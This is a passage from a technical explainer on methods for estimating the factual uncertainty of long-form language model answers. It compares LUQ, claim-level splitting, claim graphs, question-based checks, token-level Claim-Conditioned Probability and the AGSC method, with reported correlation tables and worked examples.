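A sliding window is a compromise between whole samples and single sentences. Luo and colleagues cut each sample into overlapping chunks, compare the sentence with every chunk, and keep the highest contrasted entailment. A sample of ten sentences could, for example, become three chunks of four sentences, with neighbouring chunks sharing one sentence. That takes three comparisons instead of ten and keeps most neighbouring facts together. Keeping the maximum can still hide a contradiction in another chunk. (*AGSC* calls the sentence the premise and the chunk the hypothesis, the reverse of the usual order.)

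### How well LUQ predicted factual precision in 2024

Zhang and colleagues tested LUQ on six models that were prominent at the time. Using a set of 500 people, they asked for biographies covering birth, education, career, awards and influence, at a sampling temperature of 0.7. The table shows the Pearson correlation between each score and the factual precision of the original answer, as measured by FActScore. BERTScore and the last two scores in the table compare whole answers.

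| Model | Average factual precision | LUQ | SelfCheckGPT (NLI) | BERTScore | Eigenvalue score | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81% | −0.60 | −0.53 | −0.45 | −0.37 | −0.04 |
| GPT-3.5 | 68% | −0.71 | −0.65 | −0.68 | −0.30 | −0.22 |
| Yi-34B | 56% | −0.74 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.49 | −0.40 |
| Tulu-2-70B | 47% | −0.78 | −0.76 | −0.56 | −0.50 | −0.53 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 43% | −0.85 | −0.84 | −0.67 | −0.73 | −0.64 |
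| Vicuna-33B | 42% | −0.72 | −0.67 | −0.38 | −0.60 | −0.58 |

LUQ had the strongest correlation for every model. The graph scores, which work well for short answers, were mostly weak here, and the number of groups did even worse. BERTScore did much better, so the main problem seems to be using entailment to compare whole texts, rather than comparing whole texts at all. In Bouchard and colleagues' 2026 tests, whole-answer BERTScore beat sentence-level contrasted entailment on biographies for all five models.

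LUQ's advantage over SelfCheckGPT was small, and by Spearman's coefficient SelfCheckGPT was slightly ahead for Gemini and Tulu. LUQ's overall lead is still a little surprising, because factual precision was measured on the original answer, which SelfCheckGPT scores directly. LUQ averages many more comparisons, and the reduction in noise probably outweighed the loss of focus on that answer. LUQ-Pair improved on LUQ for all six models, but only by 0.01 to 0.03.

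The results did not depend entirely on FActScore or on biographies. When annotators graded 50 of Yi's biographies by hand, LUQ correlated with their grades at −0.69. Zhang and colleagues also built a set of 180 diseases, from very well known to obscure, and tested two models on it. For GPT-3.5, the correlation was −0.67 with LUQ and −0.59 with SelfCheckGPT. For Yi, it was about −0.7 with LUQ and −0.65 with SelfCheckGPT.

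LUQ's average uncertainty was also close to the average share of unsupported claims. The two figures were 21% and 19% for GPT-4 and 62% and 57% for Gemini, and they differed by at most about six percentage points for any model. LUQ may still be miscalibrated for individual answers, because overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in an average.

### Why the correlation was weakest for GPT-4

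GPT-4 was the most accurate model, and most of its answers combined high factual precision with low uncertainty. Such a narrow range of scores can weaken a correlation. For example, if one model has a correlation of −0.85, and a second has the same linear relationship and random scatter but uncertainty scores spread only half as widely, the second model's correlation would be −0.63. A given difference in uncertainty would still predict the same average difference in factual precision in both models. GPT-4's correlation was similar, at −0.60.

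Refusals narrowed the range further. GPT-4 declined to answer 13% of the questions, including about 25% of those on rare people and 30% of those on very rare ones. The correlation excludes the questions it refused, on which it would probably have been least accurate and least consistent. Errors that GPT-4 repeated in every sample could also have weakened the correlation, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

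Zhang and colleagues reply that less accurate models, which rarely express uncertainty, need an external score more. That is true, but it limits how much readers can infer about better models from the 2024 figures.

### Sampling settings and later results

Temperature affects LUQ much as it affects semantic entropy. With GPT-3.5, Yi and Vicuna, raising the temperature from a low value strengthened LUQ's correlation up to a point, after which the gains shrank and could reverse. Zhang and colleagues suspect that very diverse samples leave too many sentences without support. Drawing more samples also strengthened the correlation, though Manakul and colleagues found diminishing returns.

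Luo and colleagues found that correlations were generally stronger when a prompt specified what a biography should contain. If a prompt only asks the model to write about Einstein, one sample may cover his physics and another his private life, leaving many sentences neutral for reasons unrelated to accuracy. The detailed prompt in the 2024 experiment therefore probably helped LUQ.

When Luo and colleagues tested LUQ on newer models, with five answers per question, the correlations were much weaker. They used biographies and LongFact, a set of prompts on 38 topics:

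| Model | Biographies, LUQ | Biographies, LUQ-Pair | LongFact, LUQ | LongFact, LUQ-Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −0.55 | −0.38 | −0.20 | −0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −0.33 | −0.41 | −0.18 | −0.29 |
| Llama3-70B | −0.32 | −0.26 | −0.04 | −0.18 |

LUQ-Pair was better on LongFact with every model, but worse on biographies with two of the three. The small, uniform gain found in 2024 therefore did not recur. The two experiments differ in too many ways to identify a single cause, but a correlation of −0.85 is clearly not typical of LUQ.

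### Refusing to answer, or choosing another model

Even a moderate correlation can be useful for deciding which answers to withhold. Zhang and colleagues removed the 15% of biographies with the highest LUQ uncertainty for each model except GPT-4:

| Model | Factual precision, all answers | Factual precision, remaining 85% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 68.3% | 75.0% |
| Yi-34B | 55.7% | 62.9% |
| Tulu-2-70B | 47.2% | 53.3% |
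| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 43.2% | 49.5% |
| Vicuna-33B | 42.5% | 47.5% |

The gains are only five to seven points, but they imply that the withheld answers had an average factual precision of about 30% for GPT-3.5 and about 8% for Gemini. The cutoff has to be set separately for each model, because a level of uncertainty that is normal for Gemini would be exceptional for GPT-3.5.

Another use of LUQ is to answer each question with the model that has the lowest uncertainty. With Tulu, Gemini and Vicuna, this raised average factual precision to 52.8%, compared with 47.2% for Tulu, the best of the three. Choosing by eccentricity, one of the graph scores, gave 43.4%, worse than always using Tulu. Combining GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 and Yi raised the figure from 72.1% to 76.6%, but mostly because the other two answered questions that GPT-4 had refused, and this comparison counts refusals as zero.

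### Sentences that are partly wrong

Two of the three Boseman biographies give his birth date as 29 November 1977, and the third gives the year as 1976. All three also state that he died on 28 August 2020 at the age of 43, which is possible only if he was born in 1976. The majority is therefore wrong, and scoring by agreement would favour the error, though the conflicting years give some warning. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) describes a harder case, in which the sampled biographies closely agree because they all build on the same false profession.

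The sentence about Boseman's birth also gives his birthplace, Anderson in South Carolina, which all three biographies agree on. LUQ gives the day, year and place a single score, so the wrong year can lower the score of the two correct facts, or the correct facts can keep the score too high for the error to show. The variant LUQ-Atomic avoids this by splitting the answer into atomic claims before testing them.

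## Splitting an answer into atomic claims and scoring each claim

Suppose a biography contains the sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1869." The city is right, but the year should be 1867. Ten samples all name Warsaw, but two give the year as 1869 and eight give 1867. Under a strict classifier, only the two samples with the wrong year entail the sentence, so it scores about 0.2. A more lenient classifier might give the other eight samples an entailment probability of 0.6 each, which raises the score to 0.68, but neither score shows that the error is in the year.

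If a program scores the two claims separately, "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" gets about 1 and "Marie Curie was born in 1869" gets about 0.2, so a reader can see that the birth year is the doubtful claim.

Sentences are often only partly right. When Bouchard and colleagues checked biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash, Wikipedia supported 72% of the claims but only 46% of the sentences. These figures imply that roughly half of the claims in an unsupported sentence were supported. Claims are also easier to grade. Two language models acting as graders agreed on 89% to 92% of claims and 82% to 85% of sentences, depending on which model had written the text.

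### How a language model extracts claims

Simple software can split an answer into sentences, but splitting it into claims takes a language model. Bouchard and colleagues prompted the model to break every sentence into pieces with one fact each, normally in subject-verb-object form, and to repeat the subject's name in each piece instead of using a pronoun. The answers in their tests had 80 to 156 words on average and yielded 22 to 32 claims, about five per sentence.

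The prompt includes a worked example about the astronaut Michael Collins, in which one sentence becomes eight claims. Five cover his birth date, his retirement, his nationality and his two professions. The other three are that he was the Command Module Pilot, the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11, and the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969. These three overlap, so one mistake about the mission would make two of the eight claims false. Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*, try to avoid this by asking for the smallest possible standalone facts without repetition.

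It is hard to define "atomic" exactly. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification*, borrow from the philosopher Bertrand Russell and describe an atomic claim as a minimal fact about one individual or about a relation between individuals. They require four properties:

- **Indivisibility:** splitting the claim further would lose meaning.
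- **Semantic integrity:** the claim keeps enough information to match the original text.
- **Verifiability:** the claim is a fact worth checking, not an opinion or common knowledge.
- **Context independence:** a reader can judge the claim without the surrounding text.

Splitting a sentence too finely can hide an error. "Marie Curie was the first chemist to win a Nobel Prize" is false, but a careless split produces "Marie Curie was a chemist" and "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize", which are both true.

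Claims need to be context-independent because the NLI classifier receives only the claim and a sample, not the rest of the original answer. "Curie shared the prize with her husband" is true of her 1903 prize but not her 1911 prize, so the claim has to name the year. Pronouns can also be ambiguous. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, one claim about the Australian politician Billy Snedden is "He was elected to the AUS Parliament". A classifier comparing this with a biography of Snedden will probably match "he" to Snedden, but it could match it to another man in the text. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that some claims can't be separated from their context.

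The model that splits the answer can also leave claims out or invent them. A missing claim gets no score, so any error in it goes undetected. An invented claim will probably have little support in the samples and lower the score of an answer that never contained it.

Bouchard and colleagues checked how often these problems occur. Two of them read 410 claims that Gemini 2.5 Flash had extracted from 15 answers, three each about people, chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Of the 410 claims, 409 were faithful to the answer and 397 could stand alone. The other 13 were correct but made sense only in context. Gemini missed three claims.

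That amounts to about one unclear claim per answer and one missing claim in every five answers, which is good enough for most purposes. But the sample was small, and the people who checked it had also designed the method. They assessed faithfulness and clarity but didn't record whether each claim contained only one fact.

Results from 2024 are much lower, mostly because the test was different. The benchmark by Zhang, Fan and colleagues contains 500 answers to Chinese questions, which annotators split into 4,956 claims. GPT-3.5 and six open models with 7 to 11 billion parameters were tested on reproducing those claims. With three examples in the prompt, Llama 3 8B did best, with an F1 score of 21% for exact matches and 44% for close matches. F1 combines the share of a model's claims that matched with the share of the annotators' claims that it found. Training Llama 3 8B on 350 of the answers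 raised the scores to 41% and 66%. A model could score badly with faithful claims if it divided or worded them differently from the annotators. The scores therefore reflect the variety of acceptable ways to split a text more than errors, and the models are long out of date.

### Averaging the support from each sample

LUQ-Atomic applies the LUQ calculation to claims instead of sentences. With n samples, the confidence in a claim a is

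C(a) = (1/n) Σ P(a | r′),

where the sum runs over the samples r′ and P is contrasted entailment, as in LUQ. Zhang and colleagues, who developed LUQ, had ChatGPT split each answer into claims. They again scored the samples as well as the original answer. Bouchard and colleagues split only the original answer and also tried the plain entailment probability for P.

The table shows the Pearson correlation with factual precision for the six models in the 2024 LUQ experiment:

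| Model | LUQ | LUQ-Atomic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −0.60 | −0.64 |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.71 | −0.76 |
| Yi-34B | −0.74 | −0.80 |
| Tulu-2-70B | −0.78 | −0.84 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | −0.85 | −0.87 |
| Vicuna-33B | −0.72 | −0.76 |

For every model, the correlation became stronger by 0.02 to 0.06, and LUQ-Atomic also beat LUQ-Pair. Zhang and colleagues warn that the comparison may be unfair. FActScore, which was used to measure factual precision, also uses ChatGPT to split answers into claims, so LUQ-Atomic shares a step with the measure it is meant to predict.

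Suppose an answer has one sentence with six true claims and another with two false ones. Its factual precision is 6/8, or 0.75. A sentence-level method that judged both sentences perfectly would score them 1 and 0, for an average of 0.5. An equally accurate claim-level method would give 0.75. It finds no more errors, but it weights the text the way FActScore does, so some of the gain may come from matching weights. Testing whether individual claims are true avoids this problem because it involves no averaging over an answer.

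Zhang and colleagues recommend ordinary LUQ for general use, and LUQ-Atomic when accuracy matters more than time and the budget allows the extra model calls.

Splitting makes the problem of omissions more visible. If only one of ten biographies mentions that Curie discovered polonium, the claim has an average entailment probability of about 0.1, the same as a false claim that appears in only one biography.

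### Linking claims and samples in a graph

Jiang and colleagues look for more information in the pattern of which claims occur together. Their method has four steps:

1. Generate one answer at temperature 0 and four or nine more at temperature 1.
2. Have the language model split five of the answers into claims and merge the lists, adding a claim only if no claim already on the list entails it.
3. Draw a line between a claim and an answer if the answer entails the claim. The same language model makes this decision, with a yes or no.
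4. Score each claim by its centrality, a measure of how well connected it is.

Each line joins a claim to an answer, so the graph is bipartite. The simplest centrality measure is degree, the number of lines that meet at a claim. Dividing a claim's degree by the number of answers gives the share of answers that entail it. This share equals the average from the previous method when every entailment probability is rounded to 0 or 1 and the original answer is counted along with the samples.

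Closeness centrality measures how few steps it takes to get from a claim to everything else in the graph. If N is the total number of claims and answers, and d(v, u) is the number of lines on the shortest path from v to u, then

closeness of v = (N − 1) / Σ d(v, u),

where the sum runs over all the other claims and answers. (This version assumes that the whole graph is connected. Otherwise, the standard correction lowers the score of claims in small, isolated parts.)

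Take three answers about Curie and four claims, so that N is 7:

| Claim | Answers that entail it | Share of answers | Total distance | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Warsaw | 1, 2, 3 | 1.00 | 9 | 0.67 |
| Won two Nobel Prizes | 1, 2 | 0.67 | 13 | 0.46 |
| Discovered polonium | 1 | 0.33 | 15 | 0.40 |
| Born in 1869 | 3 | 0.33 | 17 | 0.35 |

The polonium claim is one step from answer 1, two steps from each of the other claims in that answer, three from each of the remaining answers and four from the claim about 1869, so its distances sum to 1 + 4 + 6 + 4 = 15. The last two claims have the same degree, but closeness ranks the true one higher because it appears in an answer whose other claims are widely shared.

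In biographies, at least one claim, such as the person's profession, usually appears in every answer. When one does, each claim is one step from every answer that entails it and three steps from the other answers. It is two steps from every claim that shares an answer with it and four steps from the other claims. Closeness therefore ranks claims by the number of answers that entail the claim plus the number of other claims that occur with it in at least one answer. For the four Curie claims, these sums are 6, 4, 3 and 2.

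One weakness is that a claim scores higher when it appears in a long answer with many other claims, even unrelated ones. If answer 1 had contained the wrong birth year and answer 3 the discovery of polonium, the false claim would have ranked higher.

In practice the extra information helped. Jiang and colleagues tested three models on biographies and on PopQA, a question set about many kinds of subject, which they adapted to ask for a paragraph of facts. They used 100 subjects from each set, which gave more than 2,000 claims per test on average, and GPT-4 Turbo labelled the claims using Wikipedia. The table shows AUROC:

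| Model and question set | Degree, 5 answers | Closeness, 5 answers | Degree, 10 answers | Closeness, 10 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, biographies | 0.835 | 0.892 | 0.852 | 0.898 |
| GPT-4, biographies | 0.812 | 0.843 | 0.839 | 0.855 |
| Llama 3 70B, biographies | 0.801 | 0.857 | 0.829 | 0.867 |
| GPT-3.5, PopQA | 0.758 | 0.792 | 0.789 | 0.809 |
| GPT-4, PopQA | 0.744 | 0.786 | 0.771 | 0.800 |
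| Llama 3 70B, PopQA | 0.735 | 0.772 | 0.756 | 0.784 |

Closeness with five answers beat degree with ten in every row. Jiang and colleagues also found that false claims tended to be further from other claims than true ones were, and closeness measures this distance. Betweenness, which counts how many shortest paths run through a claim, and eigenvector centrality, which favours claims with well-connected neighbours, did worse than degree in all 12 tests. On a third question set, Natural Questions, closeness and degree differed by at most about 0.01, though the automatic labels there wrongly marked more true claims as false.

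Part of the advantage probably comes from breaking ties. With five answers, degree can take only a few values, so many claims get the same score. When Jiang and colleagues broke the ties by adding the model's stated confidence in each claim, AUROC for GPT-3.5's biographies rose from 0.835 to 0.870, more than halfway to 0.892. An NLI classifier's graded probabilities rarely produce ties, which may be why Bouchard and colleagues later found almost no difference between closeness and average entailment.

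The claims in these tests also came from all five split answers, not just the original one. Many would have appeared in only one of the five, which makes them easier to identify as doubtful. The AUROC could be lower for the claims within a given answer, which is what a reader of that answer cares about.

### Asking the model about each claim

Asking the model about the claim deals with omissions more directly. If nine biographies leave out polonium, the model can still answer "Which element did Marie Curie name after Poland?"

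Farquhar and colleagues used this approach to apply semantic entropy to whole paragraphs. They extracted the claims, had a language model write questions that each claim could answer, sampled several answers to each question, and computed semantic entropy over those answers. This turns each claim into a short-answer problem, where entailment works best. They decided against having the model regenerate each sentence several times from the preceding text and comparing the versions, because one version might describe a person's family and another their profession, and the entropy would then reflect uncertainty about what to mention next.

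They tested this on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other biographical coverage online, and labelled the claims by hand. The test was small, but they deliberately chose people the model was likely to make mistakes about.

The method depends on questions that have one correct answer, which are often impossible to write for very small claims. Bouchard and colleagues give the example "Katherine Ryan was an actor." The obvious question is "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", but she is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer. If three of five sampled answers are "comedian", one is "presenter" and one is "actress", the semantic entropy is 0.95 nats even though every answer is correct. "Who worked as an actor?" has thousands of correct answers, and "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" has only one but reveals it.

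The full sentence, which lists all five professions, works better because "What professions did Katherine Ryan hold?" has one correct answer, the complete list. Farquhar and colleagues split the biographies in their study into pieces that can contain several atomic claims, which probably made it easier to write good questions. For the other methods, smaller claims are better because they locate errors more precisely.

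Asking a model whether its own claim is true carries some information, so Bouchard and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that a question containing the answer makes the check meaningless. When Jiang and colleagues asked repeatedly and counted how often the model answered "True", AUROC on biographies was between 0.58 and 0.76 for the three models. Counting the answers that entail a claim gave a higher AUROC, between 0.80 and 0.85.

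Claims that can't stand alone are most harmful here, because they lead to questions like "When was he elected?", which can't be answered without the original text. The version that Bouchard and colleagues tested has another problem. It compares the answers only with each other, not with the claim. If the claim is that Curie was born in 1869 and the model answers "1867" every time, the answers agree perfectly and the false claim gets full confidence. Comparing the answers with the claim too would catch this.

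### Looking at alternative words

*Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) presents Claim-Conditioned Probability, which estimates uncertainty without sampling more answers. It uses the words the model could have written at each point in its original answer. The model can be uncertain about the next word because it could state a different fact, because it could word the same fact differently, or because it doesn't know the fact. Only the last of these suggests an error, so the method uses NLI to remove the effects of the other two.

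For each word, the program takes the ten most likely alternatives, including the word itself, and puts each one in its place. The NLI classifier then compares the changed text with the original. Suppose the model has written "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" and these were the main options for the last word:

| Word | Probability | NLI label | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | 0.50 | Entailment | Same fact |
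| Warszawa | 0.05 | Entailment | Same fact in other words |
| 1867 | 0.30 | Neutral | A different kind of fact |
| Paris | 0.10 | Contradiction | A rival answer |

The word's score is the total probability of the options labelled entailment, divided by the total for entailment and contradiction:

CCP(word) = (0.50 + 0.05) / (0.50 + 0.05 + 0.10) = 0.85.

The raw probability of "Warsaw" is only 0.50, mainly because the model might have given the year instead. The formula has the same form as contrasted entailment, since both drop the neutral class, but its probabilities come from the model that wrote the answer, and NLI only sorts the options. The confidence in a claim is the product of its words' scores, with function words such as "in" counting as 1, and the uncertainty is one minus that product.

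Fadeeva and colleagues tested the method on biographies of 100 famous people, using FActScore to label the claims. They compared it with four simpler scores, such as the probability of the claim's words or the model's answer when asked whether the claim is true. The method's AUROC was 0.66 for Mistral 7B (against 0.60 for the best simpler score), 0.66 for Vicuna 13B (0.61), 0.71 for Jais 13B (0.64) and 0.58 for GPT-3.5 (0.54). The GPT-3.5 result may have been lower because the interface returned at most five alternatives per word. In a separate test, using five alternatives instead of ten lowered AUROC by 0.02. The method also beat the simpler scores on hand-labelled claims in Chinese, Arabic and Russian.

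These figures are lower than those of Jiang and colleagues, but the two studies used different models, people and claims. Fadeeva and colleagues considered methods that compare samples too slow and didn't include any, so we can't tell from their experiment whether alternative words are a better guide than repeated answers.

They also had annotators check 100 claims by Vicuna. Against these labels, Claim-Conditioned Probability had an AUROC of 0.78 and FActScore 0.72, although FActScore had access to Wikipedia. With only 100 claims, the difference could easily be due to chance. The more important result is that FActScore labelled only 77% of the claims correctly. Zhang and colleagues cite an error rate below 2%, but that is for average factual precision, where mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. Labels for single claims can be much noisier, and random labelling errors generally make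 every score look worse than it is.

The NLI classifier again worked best on short texts, in this case only the part of the claim up to the word in question. Using the whole preceding part of the sentence instead lowered AUROC by more than 0.07, and using the word alone lowered it by 0.02. A classifier with 22 million parameters did as well as the usual one with about 350 million.

Each word's probability depends on the text before it, so the model may be almost certain about false details that follow from an earlier mistake. The method also has to trace each claim back to the words of the answer, which failed for about 5% of Vicuna's claims. Its main limitation is that it needs token probabilities, which makes it a white-box method.

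### What the methods cost

Bouchard and colleagues give formulas for how much computation the methods that compare samples need. The table applies these formulas to a typical answer from their experiments, with 25 claims and ten samples. Merging the claims from all the samples produced about three times as many distinct claims as the original answer had, so the graph has 75 claims. The table uses one question per claim and six answers per question, as in their tests. The figures for the full LUQ-Atomic score follow from its definition.

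| Method | Extra language model calls | NLI comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Average entailment, original answer only | 11 | 250 |
| LUQ-Atomic, all answers | 21 | 2,750 |
| Claim graph | 31 | 750 |
| Questions | 176 | 125 |
| Claim-Conditioned Probability | At least 1 | About 10 per content word |

Average entailment takes 11 calls, ten to generate the samples and one to split the original answer. The graph takes another 20 calls to split the samples and merge their claims, and the merges have to run in sequence, which adds to the delay. The original method of Jiang and colleagues uses a language model instead of an NLI classifier to decide whether each answer entails each claim. That would replace the 750 comparisons with about as many model calls, so the original method needs much more computation than the table shows.

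Using questions requires by far the most calls, but each call produces only a few words, compared with about 90 for a sampled biography. Claim-Conditioned Probability can require hundreds of NLI comparisons, but they are very short and run in batches. In a test with Mistral 7B, it added only 3% to 8% to the time needed to write the biographies and compute the simplest probability score. This excludes the time needed to extract claims and match them to the text.

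Bouchard and colleagues ran the NLI comparisons on one modest graphics card. A full set of 400 or 500 answers took about 2.5 hours with average entailment (roughly 20 seconds per answer) and 7.5 hours with the graph (roughly one minute per answer). Testing whole sentences took half an hour, because there were about a fifth as many sentences as claims. They left out matching every claim with the most similar claim in each sample, as LUQ-Pair does with sentences, because it would have taken about 6,250 comparisons per answer.

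## Combining claim scores into sentence and answer scores

A list of 25 claim scores helps a reader find the doubtful parts of an answer, but a system that must either show or withhold the answer needs a single number. That number can represent either how much of the answer is right or whether any of it is wrong. An answer with 24 true claims and one false one has a factual precision of 0.96. This is excellent for a biography, but the one false claim could be dangerous in medical advice.

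Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, point out that someone who knows only that an answer has a confidence of 0.7 can't tell which of its sentences to trust. The figure is also ambiguous, since it could mean that about 70% of the claims are right or that there is a 70% chance that all of them are.

### Averages and minimums

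Take an answer with two sentences. Sentence 1 has one claim, which scores 0.9. Sentence 2 has four claims, which score 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. The score of the whole answer depends heavily on the aggregation rule:

| Rule | Score | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over all claims | 0.58 | Every claim equally |
| Mean of the sentence means | 0.70 | Every sentence equally |
| Mean of the sentence minima | 0.50 | The weakest claim in each sentence |
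| Geometric mean over all claims | 0.42 | Every claim, but low scores pull harder |
| Overall minimum | 0.10 | The weakest claim in the answer |

The mean over claims is the natural choice for predicting factual precision, the fraction of claims that are true. If the scores are calibrated, their sum is the expected number of true claims, here 2.9 out of 5. This holds even when the claims depend on each other, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values.

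Averaging within sentences first gives the claim in sentence 1 half of the total weight and each claim in sentence 2 only an eighth, so the result depends on where the sentences break. Splitting sentence 2 into one sentence with the claims scoring 0.9 and 0.8 and another with those scoring 0.2 and 0.1 would lower the mean of the sentence means from 0.70 to 0.63 and raise the mean of the minima from 0.50 to 0.60, although the answer would contain the same facts.

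A single bad claim hardly affects any mean of the claim scores in a long answer. With 25 claims, lowering one score from 0.9 to 0.1 lowers the mean by 0.03. Abbasli and colleagues encountered a version of this problem with DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. When they extracted claims from the full text, they got many intermediate steps, and averaging over these diluted the score of the final answer. If 20 steps each score 0.9 and the final answer scores 0.2, the mean is still 0.87. They recommend extracting claims only from the final answer.

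Bouchard and colleagues mainly use the mean of the claim scores, which predicted factual precision better than the minimum in their comparison. They still suggest the minimum for high-risk uses, where flagging any possibly unsupported claim matters more than estimating average accuracy.

### The probability that everything is right

A sentence is true only if all its claims are. If the claim scores are read as probabilities p₁ to pₙ, they limit the probability of the whole sentence without fixing it:

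max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all claims true) ≤ the smallest p.

The upper limit holds because the whole sentence can't be more probable than its least probable claim. The lower limit holds because the chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the chances that each claim is false. For sentence 2, that sum is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 2.0, which is above 1, so the lower limit is zero. The sentence's probability is therefore between 0 and 0.1, although its mean claim score is 0.5.

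Multiplying the four scores gives 0.014, but this assumes that the claims are independent, which claims from one answer rarely are. Of the three overlapping claims about Michael Collins as Command Module Pilot, the most specific implies the other two, so the probability that all three are true equals the smallest of their three probabilities. Multiplying them would count the same doubt three times. Claims can also contradict each other, like the 1977 birth date and the age at death in the biographies of Chadwick Boseman. The probability that both are true is then zero, even if the product of their scores is not.

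CVS Health's *Claim-QA Uncertainty Quantification (Long-Text)*, a tutorial for the software by Bouchard and colleagues, uses the mean by default and recommends the minimum for "more conservative scoring". The minimum is never higher than the mean, but it is still the highest probability that the claim scores allow for the whole answer being right. Suppose an answer has 25 claims, each with a 0.95 probability of being true. The mean and the minimum are both 0.95. If the claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is only 0.28, and if they are not, it could be as low as zero.

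These calculations assume that the scores are calibrated, but entailment scores usually are not. Small errors also compound quickly. If the true probability of each of the 25 claims is 0.85, the product falls from 0.28 to 0.02. Abbasli and colleagues tried to correct claim scores by fitting temperature or Platt scaling, two simple adjustment curves, to claims with known correctness. Their claim-level method combines agreement between samples with other confidence signals. On TriviaQA, its calibration error ranged from 0.006 for GPT-4o to 0.200 for Llama 3.1 8B, so the correction does not guarantee calibrated scores.

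Averaging each claim's support across samples loses information about which claims appear together. Suppose two claims each appear in five of ten samples. Half of the samples support both claims if they appear in the same five, but none do if they appear in different ones. A program can count the samples that support every claim in the sentence, or test the whole sentence against each sample, which gives the same result if the classifier is consistent. Omissions matter more with either method, because a sample has to mention every claim to support the sentence.

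### AGSC: splitting only some of the sentences

Splitting every sentence into claims is slow, and many sentences don't need it. Luo and colleagues published a selective method, AGSC (short for "adaptive granularity and semantic clustering"), in April 2026. It works as follows:

1. Sample five answers at a temperature of 0.7 and treat the first as the original answer.
2. For each sentence in the original answer, run the NLI classifier against each of the other four answers and average the probabilities of entailment, neutral and contradiction.
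3. If entailment or contradiction has the highest average, keep the sentence whole.
4. If neutral has the highest average, look at the gap between the averages for entailment and contradiction. Split the sentence into atomic claims if the gap is larger than 0.1, and skip it otherwise.
5. Give each remaining sentence or claim an uncertainty of one minus its average contrasted entailment.
6. Group these units by topic and combine their uncertainties into one score for the answer.

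For example, if the average probabilities are 0.16 for entailment, 0.80 for neutral and 0.04 for contradiction, the gap between entailment and contradiction is 0.12, so the program splits the sentence. If the averages are 0.03, 0.96 and 0.01, the gap is 0.02, and the program skips the sentence.

Luo and colleagues illustrate the rule with answers about the film *Black Swan*. One answer ends by calling the film a layered, dark exploration of the pursuit of perfection. The other answers neither support nor contradict this opinion, so the program skips it. Another sentence names Darren Aronofsky as the director and co-writer with Mark Heyman. A different answer lists three writers, including Heyman but not Aronofsky. Splitting the sentence separates the supported claims about the director and Heyman from the doubtful claim that Aronofsky co-wrote the film.

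The evaluation used 500 biographies and 380 LongFact prompts. The table shows correlations with factual precision, where a value closer to −1 is better. "Best earlier score" is the strongest of 11 other methods. In every row, that was LUQ or one of its variants.

| Data and model | LUQ-Atomic (Pearson) | Best earlier score (Pearson) | AGSC (Pearson) | AGSC (Spearman) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, GPT-4.1-mini | −0.57 | −0.57 | −0.71 | −0.67 |
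| Biographies, Qwen2.5-32B | −0.52 | −0.52 | −0.65 | −0.65 |
| Biographies, Llama3-70B | −0.24 | −0.32 | −0.34 | −0.34 |
| LongFact, GPT-4.1-mini | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.37 | −0.46 |
| LongFact, Qwen2.5-32B | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.29 | −0.26 |
| LongFact, Llama3-70B | −0.13 | −0.18 | −0.18 | −0.23 |

The improvement is large for two models on biographies and small elsewhere. In the last row, LUQ-Pair was ahead by 0.003. AGSC had the strongest Spearman correlation in all six rows, though it led by only 0.001 on Llama's biographies.

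AGSC also took about 60% less time than LUQ-Atomic, mainly because it split only about a quarter of the sentences that LUQ-Atomic would have split. With GPT-4.1-mini, Luo and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of the method to see which of them mattered:

| Version | Biographies (Pearson) | LongFact (Pearson) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | −0.71 | −0.37 |
| No keep, split or skip rule | −0.51 | −0.29 |
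| Skipped sentences get an uncertainty of 0.5 | −0.54 | −0.20 |
| Neutral probability counts half | −0.56 | −0.20 |
| No topic groups | −0.68 | −0.20 |
| Each unit belongs to one topic only (K-means) | −0.53 | −0.23 |

On biographies, the rule for keeping, splitting and skipping sentences clearly helped. The evidence from LongFact is weaker, because removing the rule left the Spearman correlation unchanged at −0.46. The gap of 0.1 gave the best trade-off between time and correlation on both datasets, but the main results come from the same datasets.

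The choice of NLI classifier mattered less than the rule did. On biographies, the correlation was −0.63 with the smaller "base" version of DeBERTa, −0.67 with BART-large, −0.69 with RoBERTa-large and −0.71 with the default, DeBERTa-v3-large. Using GPT-5 as the classifier strengthened it modestly, to −0.74, but GPT-5 is far more expensive.

### A clustering step that cancels out

The topic groups are meant to keep minor or off-topic passages from dominating the score. The program turns each unit into an embedding and fits a Gaussian mixture model, which gives the unit a degree of membership in each topic, with the degrees adding up to 1. For example, a sentence about an actor's first film might belong 70% to "career" and 30% to "early life".

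Let g(h, k) be the membership of unit h in topic k, and U(h) the unit's uncertainty. The published formulas are

mass of a topic: M(k) = Σ g(h, k), summed over the units

uncertainty of a topic: U(k) = Σ g(h, k) U(h) / M(k)

uncertainty of the answer: U = Σ M(k) U(k) / Σ M(k), summed over the topics.

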